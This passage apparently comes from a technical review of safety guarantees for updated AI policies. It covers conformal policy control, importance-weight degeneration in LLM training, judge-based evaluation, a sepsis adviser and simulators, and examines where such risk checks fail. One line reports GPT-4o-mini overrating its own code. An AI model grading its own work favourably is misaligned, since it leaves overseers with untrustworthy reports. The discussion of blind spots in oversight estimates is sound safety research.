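The active-learning test used data on a robot arm, airfoil noise and medical spending. None of these data sets has a natural safety constraint, so Prinster and colleagues made one. They ranked the records by how well each followed the main pattern of variation in the data, and made unusual records more likely to be infeasible. An agent that looks for uncertain cases tends to choose unusual records, so its goal conflicts with the constraint.

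Conformal policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices within the 20% tolerance on all three data sets, and the model's test error still fell, in some cases below the error without any control. Prinster and colleagues suggest that avoiding infeasible records makes learning more efficient. In this simulation, infeasible records still returned labels, but noisier ones, so part of the benefit comes from how they built the task.

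The agent started with 48 records, of which only about 10 were for calibration, and each of the 10 rounds had a one-half probability of adding another calibration record. With 10 calibration records and a 20% tolerance, the largest weight can be at most about 2.5, even if all the records are feasible. If two of the 10 were infeasible, the estimated risk of the starting policy would rise to 3/11, or 27%, which is above the tolerance, and the agent would have to keep that policy. The test therefore covers only short moves away from the old data.

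The starting policy may also have been less safe than the method requires. In the listed settings, half of all records are infeasible, and the starting policy is only 2.7 times as likely to choose the most typical record as the least typical. By a rough calculation, about a third or more of its choices would then be infeasible, well above 20%. The reported risk met the tolerance, so the published description probably leaves out part of the procedure.

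### A small language model that proposes sequences

The sequence task is the closest of the three to training a language model. It uses an Ehrlich function, an artificial puzzle that imitates the search for a better antibody. Each sequence has 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. Its score depends on how much of each of four hidden patterns it contains. Each pattern has four symbols with set gaps between them. Some symbols may never follow certain others, and a sequence that breaks this rule is infeasible and gets no usable score.

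To obtain a safe policy, Prinster and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects sequences, until they had about 100,000 scored examples. They then trained Pythia, a small language model, to turn a sequence into a similar but better one. In each of 20 further rounds, they trained the model with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse sequences. They chose this method because earlier work found that it produces many infeasible sequences.

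The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% without control. Control let the user set this share through α, and the scores still improved over the rounds. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the agent wasted fewer evaluations. For example, 100 evaluations return 20 usable scores if 80% of proposals are infeasible, and 35 if 65% are.

This is encouraging evidence for the algorithm as people would run it in practice. The weights came from the approximation that treats all past policies as one mixture, and the largest weight was estimated from samples, yet the control still worked over many rounds. But performance improved at tolerances that allowed most proposals to fail, which is acceptable when a failure only wastes one evaluation. A medical assistant would need a far lower tolerance, and this test provides no evidence that the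 assistant would also become more helpful at that tolerance.

The sequences are also short, which keeps the weights small. If every ratio is 1.1, the weight, which is their product, is about 21 for 32 symbols and about 190 million for a 200-word answer.

### Comparison with a tuned optimizer

Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of a system by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using that model to choose the next test. Prinster and colleagues applied it to a function of two variables, with an allowed region that the agent had to discover. The safe policy was a bell curve that lay mostly inside this region but away from the best point.

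One experiment compared a standard constrained optimizer with the same optimizer under conformal policy control. It tested the standard version at temperatures of 2, 1 and 0.1, which control how random the optimizer's choices are. At all three, the standard version broke the constraint more often than the 40% tolerance allowed. Lower temperatures seemed to reduce early violations slightly, but not enough to meet the tolerance. With conformal policy control, the violation rate stayed well below 40% at every temperature, and the results were as good or slightly better.

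The comparison shows how hard it can be to reach a chosen risk level by adjusting a setting that has no direct connection to risk. It is less convincing as evidence that one method is better than the other, because the controlled optimizer stays close to a policy known to be mostly safe, while the standard one has to learn where the safety boundary is by crossing it. The low violation rate also means that the controlled agent used only part of its risk tolerance. This did not hurt its performance here, but it could matter in a task where the best actions lie far from the safe policy.

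The paper describes violation rates and performance for all three tasks, but its text does not give the values of β that the searches chose or the effective sample sizes. Readers can therefore see that the agents stayed within their tolerances, but not how far they had moved. Researchers would need to publish β and the effective sample size for every round to find the distance at which control begins to fail or stops the agent.

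### A filter for medical answers

The assistant's policy doesn't change in the same paper's test on medical questions, although that test may look like the most relevant one for an AI assistant. GPT-3.5-Turbo had already written all the answers, and GPT-4o had split them into separate claims. The test varied only the level of model confidence a claim needed to pass a filter. Old and new answers came from the same distribution, so the data needed no reweighting.

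This experiment tests generalized conformal risk control. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method held the share of false claims among the remaining claims within the tolerance, for every tolerance from 0.5% to 10%. It also retained at least as many true claims as two more conservative methods, and often many more.

These tolerances are much lower than those in the policy experiments, which was possible because there were about 3,400 answers for calibration. The labels are a weakness, since GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. Any claim it wrongly accepted would count as true in both the calibration and test data, so the experiment couldn't reveal the error.

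### When the surroundings react

In all these tasks, an action has the same result whichever policy chose it. For example, a protein's brightness doesn't depend on why an engineer made it. Errors can be more severe when the surroundings react to the agent, as pedestrians do to a self-driving car.

In the protein experiments, intervals with incorrect weights lost some coverage, but coverage collapsed when Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues left pedestrians' reactions out of robust conformal planning. Their result comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show whether developers could choose a sufficient margin for real pedestrians.

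### From a 20% tolerance to one in 10,000

High tolerances let these experiments work with few records. In the first round, a policy whose largest weight is W needs at least W(1 − α)/α calibration records to pass, even if none of them shows harm. The table gives this minimum for an agent that keeps its old policy (W = 1) and for one that may make some actions five times as likely.

| Tolerance | Harmless records needed, W = 1 | Harmless records needed, W = 5 |
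|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 |
| 5% | 19 | 95 |
| 1% | 99 | 495 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 49,995 |

A safety case, in which developers argue that a system is safe enough to use, may have to cover harms as rare as one in 10,000 answers. At that level, the agent could not move at all with the 10 records from the active-learning test. A single harmful record with a weight of 5 would raise the requirement in the last row to about 100,000.

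The approximations might also matter more at such low tolerances. If a violation is common, a sample of a few hundred proposals will contain many examples, and an error in a few weights changes the estimated risk only slightly. If a harm occurs only one time in 10,000, the estimate may depend on one or two records, and the sample used to find the largest weight may miss the dangerous action. The agents in these experiments had at most 14 million parameters and ran for at most 70 rounds, so we don't know how such errors would build up in a large model that is updated hundreds of times.

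Researchers could study this without putting anyone at risk. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's violation rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. That many trials would be impractical if a doctor had to judge each one, but a computer can check a sequence for forbidden pairs almost instantly. The main obstacle would be finding a safe policy that breaks the rule less than once in 10,000 proposals and still leaves the optimizer something to improve.

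## Measurements from language-model training and logged decisions

Researchers training larger language models have also measured how quickly likelihood ratios become unequal, usually so they can reuse old data and save computing time. Most use these ratios to decide how to change a model rather than whether it is safe.

### Weights in a team of language models

Some systems divide a task among several language-model agents that take turns adding messages to a shared text. Developers can train these agents one at a time. Generating new conversations takes a lot of compute, so developers often record one batch and use it for every agent's update. After the first update, however, the team writes different conversations, so the second agent learns to answer messages that its teammates no longer send.

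Xie, Liu and colleagues (*TeamTR*, 2026) measured this effect with 8-billion-parameter agents on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They computed the weights that would make the recorded conversations represent the updated team. Each weight is a product over all the messages the updated agents wrote.

| Team size | Agents already updated | ESS, share of batch | 99th percentile of weights | Largest weight |
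|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 42% | 13 | 87 |
| Three | 2 | 18% | 39 | 312 |
| Five | 1 | 41% | 13 | 92 |
| Five | 2 | 17% | 41 | 338 |
| Five | 3 | 8% | 127 | 1,247 |
| Five | 4 | 4% | 385 | 4,582 |

Every further update cut the ESS by at least half. The updates were small, with a target KL divergence of at most 0.01 per message on average, but that average doesn't limit the ratio for a whole conversation.

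The largest weight would be the bigger problem for developers who wanted to certify such a team from old records. At a 5% tolerance, the conformal rule needs about 1,700 harmless records when the largest weight is 87 and about 87,000 when it is 4,582.

Likelihood ratios average 1 over data from the old policy, so at most a tenth of them can exceed 10 in a large sample. In the five-agent figures, 15% did after four updates. Possible reasons are that the team had already trained on some of these conversations, which can raise their probability, or that the recorded probabilities were inaccurate. In either case, weighting by these ratios could not have given an unbiased estimate of risk.

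Reweighting recorded conversations improved training only slightly. A three-agent team solved 71.1% of the problems when it reused recorded conversations without correction, 74.5% with reweighting, and 88.1% when it generated new conversations before each update. The new conversations increased the number of tokens by only 11%. In teams of two to eight smaller agents, the error from reusing recorded conversations grew roughly with the square of the team size. With eight agents, accuracy on an easier benchmark was 58.7% with recorded conversations and 87.9% with new ones.

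### How stale data destabilizes training

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes a batch of answers and is updated only after the longest one is finished. In asynchronous training, one group of machines keeps writing answers while another updates the model, so the answers come from a version that may be several updates old.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using answers written by versions of the model up to 10 updates old. They truncated every importance weight at 8, but the effective sample size (ESS) still fell. The KL divergence between the version that wrote the answers and the version being trained then spiked, and accuracy dropped sharply.

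The trainer estimates the gradient, the direction of fastest improvement, as a weighted average over answers. The variance of this estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the effective sample size (ESS). If a batch of 256 answers has an ESS of 4, its gradient is about as noisy as one from four answers, but the trainer still takes a step sized for 256. A large step in a bad direction can move the model further from the version that generated the answers, which makes the next weights more unequal.

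Huang and colleagues therefore tie the size of each update to the ESS:

learning rate = usual rate · √(ESS share now / ESS share with fresh data).

If the effective sample size (ESS) share is 90% with fresh data and 18% with stale data, the learning rate is multiplied by the square root of 18/90, which reduces it to 45% of its usual value. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for common optimizers that the learning rate can double when the batch is four times as large. The ESS share can be below 100% even with fresh data, partly because of the mismatch between generating and training software.

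They also change the baseline that the trainer subtracts from each answer's reward. The baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate is a weighted average of the rewards, in which an answer with weight w counts in proportion to w² times the squared length of its gradient. Suppose one answer has a weight of 4 and a reward of 1, four others have a weight of 1 and a reward of 0, and all five gradients are equally long. With the plain average reward of 0.2 as the baseline, the first answer pushes the model with a strength of 4 · (1 − 0.2) = 3.2. The new baseline is 16/20 = 0.8, which reduces that push to 4 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.8.

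With both changes, training remained stable when answers were up to 128 updates old. On a long task with tools, where answers were up to two updates old, the method matched ordinary training's best accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105. A run that only truncated the weights collapsed.

This makes training more efficient, but it would be a weak safety rule. Because the step size scales with the square root of the ESS, an ESS at 1% of its usual value still allows a step a tenth of the usual size. Many such steps can take the model any distance, whereas a ratio cap calibrated on harm would stop it.

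### A bad gradient and a failed guarantee

If the gradient estimate is poor, the next version of the model may be worse, but trainers can detect this by testing it on fresh problems and return to an earlier version. They can also accept some bias in exchange for less noise, so it is reasonable for them to truncate a weight of 312 to 8. In a risk bound, however, developers would have to count all the weight they cut off as potentially harmful.

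Stable training does not imply low risk. These mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers, and a model could improve steadily on that measure while a rare harmful behaviour became more common. A collapse in mathematical accuracy during training would also harm nobody. The experiments are good evidence about how fast weights degenerate, but they don't test whether a safety guarantee would have held.

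Xie and colleagues use trust-region theory to derive a lower bound on how much each round of updates improves the team. One term in the bound depends on the true advantage of each message, which nobody can observe, so they substitute an approximation computed from training logs. They advise readers to treat the result as a diagnostic rather than a literal guarantee.

### Reweighting logged answers

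Evaluation is a closer test because the estimate itself is the final product. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models. The old policy was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They collected answers from four other policies as well and had GPT-5 grade all the answers for quality, treating its grades as the truth. They then tried to predict each policy's average grade from the old policy's answers alone.

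| New policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, smoothed weights | Old answers typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model, 405 billion parameters | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful model | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

For the last three policies, almost 5,000 answers gave an effective sample size of only 20 to 35. One of the three was the same model with different instructions, which is usually a much smaller change than retraining.

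The first row is a control because its two policies are identical, so every weight should be 1 and the ESS should be 100%. Landesberg and Narayan obtained the probabilities by feeding each recorded answer back into the model through a commercial service. Small differences in rounding, or in how the software splits text into tokens, add up over a long answer. By a rough calculation, independent errors of about 7% in each token's ratio would reduce the ESS to 26% over 300 tokens.

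Conformal policy control requires an agent to compute its own action probabilities, and this result shows that whether it can do so depends on the software. Developers can run the same check before trusting any weights. If an unchanged copy of the model has an ESS far below 100%, the recorded probabilities are wrong.

### A high effective sample size without a useful estimate

Landesberg and Narayan next smoothed the weights. They used a cheap model as a judge to score every answer, then replaced the raw weights with ones that rose or fell gradually with this score. The ESS rose above 80% for every policy. But when they used the smoothed weights to pick the better of two policies, they were right only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

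They explain this by poor coverage. First they define a region that contains 90% of the new policy's own answers, those whose tokens it finds least surprising on average. Let a be the share of the new policy's answers in this region (0.9 by construction), b the old policy's share, and σ the smallest standard deviation of the grades for any prompt and answer there. For n records, they prove that

standard error ≥ σ · a / √(b · n) · √(1 + χ²),

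where χ² compares the two policies inside the region only. They advise against relying on old records if b is below 70%, and only the identical copy passed this test. They also prove that b falls exponentially with the length of the answer, so reweighting gets worse for longer answers even if the probabilities are exact.

The formula suggests that unequal weights still account for most of the problem. For the larger model, a/√b is about 2 and the paper reports an overall factor of 24, so differences in the weights inside the region must contribute a factor of about 12. Some of this may be error in the probabilities, and Landesberg and Narayan say they can't separate the two causes.

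Smoothing's failure also has a simpler explanation. When all the weights are close to 1, the weighted average is close to the plain average, so every new policy gets roughly the old policy's grade. This fits another of their results. Excluding the unhelpful model, the smoothed estimates had a typical error of only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as low as the best methods. The remaining policies were similar in quality, so the old policy's grade was a good estimate for each but couldn't be used to rank them. If developers used such weights to estimate safety, a new assistant would be rated about as safe as the old one, whatever it did.

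### Records of sepsis treatment

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment adviser for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The adviser was built from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays. Every four hours, it chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

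In a system studied by Pei and colleagues, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes several treatments, and a separate numerical model selects the one with the best predicted long-term outcome. There are only 25 possible treatment combinations, so they can compute the exact probability of each. If the language model proposes N treatments, selection can make any treatment at most N times as likely as it was under the language model alone. This resembles a quantilizer, but the cap is relative to the language model's proposals, not to what doctors did. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the cap doesn't guarantee that the records cover every selected treatment.

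Even with a cap on each decision's weight, the weight for a whole stay can also grow, because the weights multiply. If the average squared weight were 1.3 for each of 18 independent decisions, which cover three days in intensive care, 1,000 patients would give an effective sample size of only about nine. Pei and colleagues cite this kind of concentration of weight on a few patients as one reason for not training the language model directly on patients' outcomes.

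They evaluated the adviser with a doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with a model of outcomes. The adviser's estimated value was 0.214 higher than that of the doctors' treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The adviser also had a higher estimated value under fitted Q evaluation, which learns to predict long-term outcomes and needs no weights.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems. When researchers clip large weights, a doubly robust estimate relies more on its outcome model, so both methods depend heavily on predictions learned from the same records. The confidence interval reflects variation between patients, but not errors the models share. Both methods also assume that the 20 recorded variables include everything that affected both treatment and outcome. If doctors gave more drugs to patients who looked sicker in ways the records don't capture,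 the drugs will seem more harmful than they are.

The study does support staying near the old policy. When the numerical model could choose only among imitated treatments, fewer of the ratios needed clipping than when it could choose among all 25, so clipping discarded less of the evidence in the weights.

### Alternatives to reweighting

If the old records can't support an estimate, developers need another source of information about the new policy. Each alternative replaces the overlap assumption with a different one.

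| Method | What developers need | Assumption in place of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | Expert judgments of the new policy's actions | Test cases resemble real ones, and experts can recognize the harm |
| Direct evaluation with a calibrated judge | New answers, a cheap judge and a few expert labels | The judge's errors average zero for the new policy too |
| Learned simulator | Records of how the environment responded to earlier agents | The simulator is accurate wherever the new agent goes |

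Fresh labels are the most dependable choice for the medical assistant, because clinicians can grade its draft answers before any patient sees one. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% takes 299 harmless answers, while showing that it is below 5% takes 59. At the ESS of 0.6% that Landesberg and Narayan measured for a change of instructions, matching 59 new records would take almost 10,000 old ones. But labelling drafts isn't enough when the harm depends on what happens after someone acts, as with a drug for sepsis.

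Direct evaluation requires fewer expert labels. In Landesberg and Narayan's version, the new policy answers all the prompts and the cheap judge scores the answers. GPT-5, standing in for an expert, grades a small share of the old policy's answers. A fitted curve then converts the judge's scores and the length of each answer into expected grades. Averaged over all their settings, this method ranked 94% of pairs correctly. With about 5,000 prompts and grades for 5% of them, it ranked 99% correctly and cost $4.05 instead of $55.

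In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals computed from the judge's raw, uncalibrated scores never contained the true value. Calibrating the scores and allowing for uncertainty in the fitted curve raised coverage to about 95%. Adding the reweighted old answers in a doubly robust estimate gave no improvement, and that estimate ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly.

Developers can test the assumption about the judge by having experts grade 50 to 200 of the new policy's answers and comparing those grades with the judge's predictions. The identical copy, the larger model and the model with changed instructions passed this test. The unhelpful model failed because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065, so an agent that improves itself shouldn't judge its own work without such a check.

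The test covers only average quality. If 1% of a policy's answers are harmful, a sample of 200 graded answers has a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if the judge gave every harmful answer a perfect score, the average would be off by at most 0.01, which a test of this size could easily miss. GPT-5's grades also measured general quality, so the accurate rankings don't show that either model would recognize a dangerous medical answer.

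Even a test run can be risky or expensive for agents that act over many steps. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a simulator on records of earlier agents. In an online-shopping task, for example, the new agent reads a page and decides what to search for or click on, and the simulator generates the next page. This repeats until the session ends. The new agent's estimated performance is the average predicted reward over many simulated sessions.

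Many text simulators write each page token by token, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of the page. This one generates a compressed version of the whole page at once, but errors can still carry over from one page to the next. If each page independently had a 98% chance of being right, a 30-page session would be entirely right only 55% of the time.

Liu and colleagues report that the simulator ranked agents correctly on a range of tasks and did better than standard methods, including reweighting. But ranking agents requires less accuracy than setting a limit on harm, because an error that affects all agents equally doesn't change their order.

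The simulator also favours pages that were followed in the records by actions the new agent would probably take. On a real site, the next page doesn't depend on what the visitor will do later. Exact likelihood ratios would cancel out this effect, but the method leaves out the old agents' probabilities because they are unknown. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to keep the simulation close to the recorded data.

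Staying close to the data is a disadvantage for the simulator when the new agent does something unprecedented. If no earlier agent deleted a customer's account, the simulator has no example of what happens next and may generate an ordinary shopping page. The simulator still returns a normal-looking score, whereas a conformal method with known probabilities would return an infinite interval for that action.
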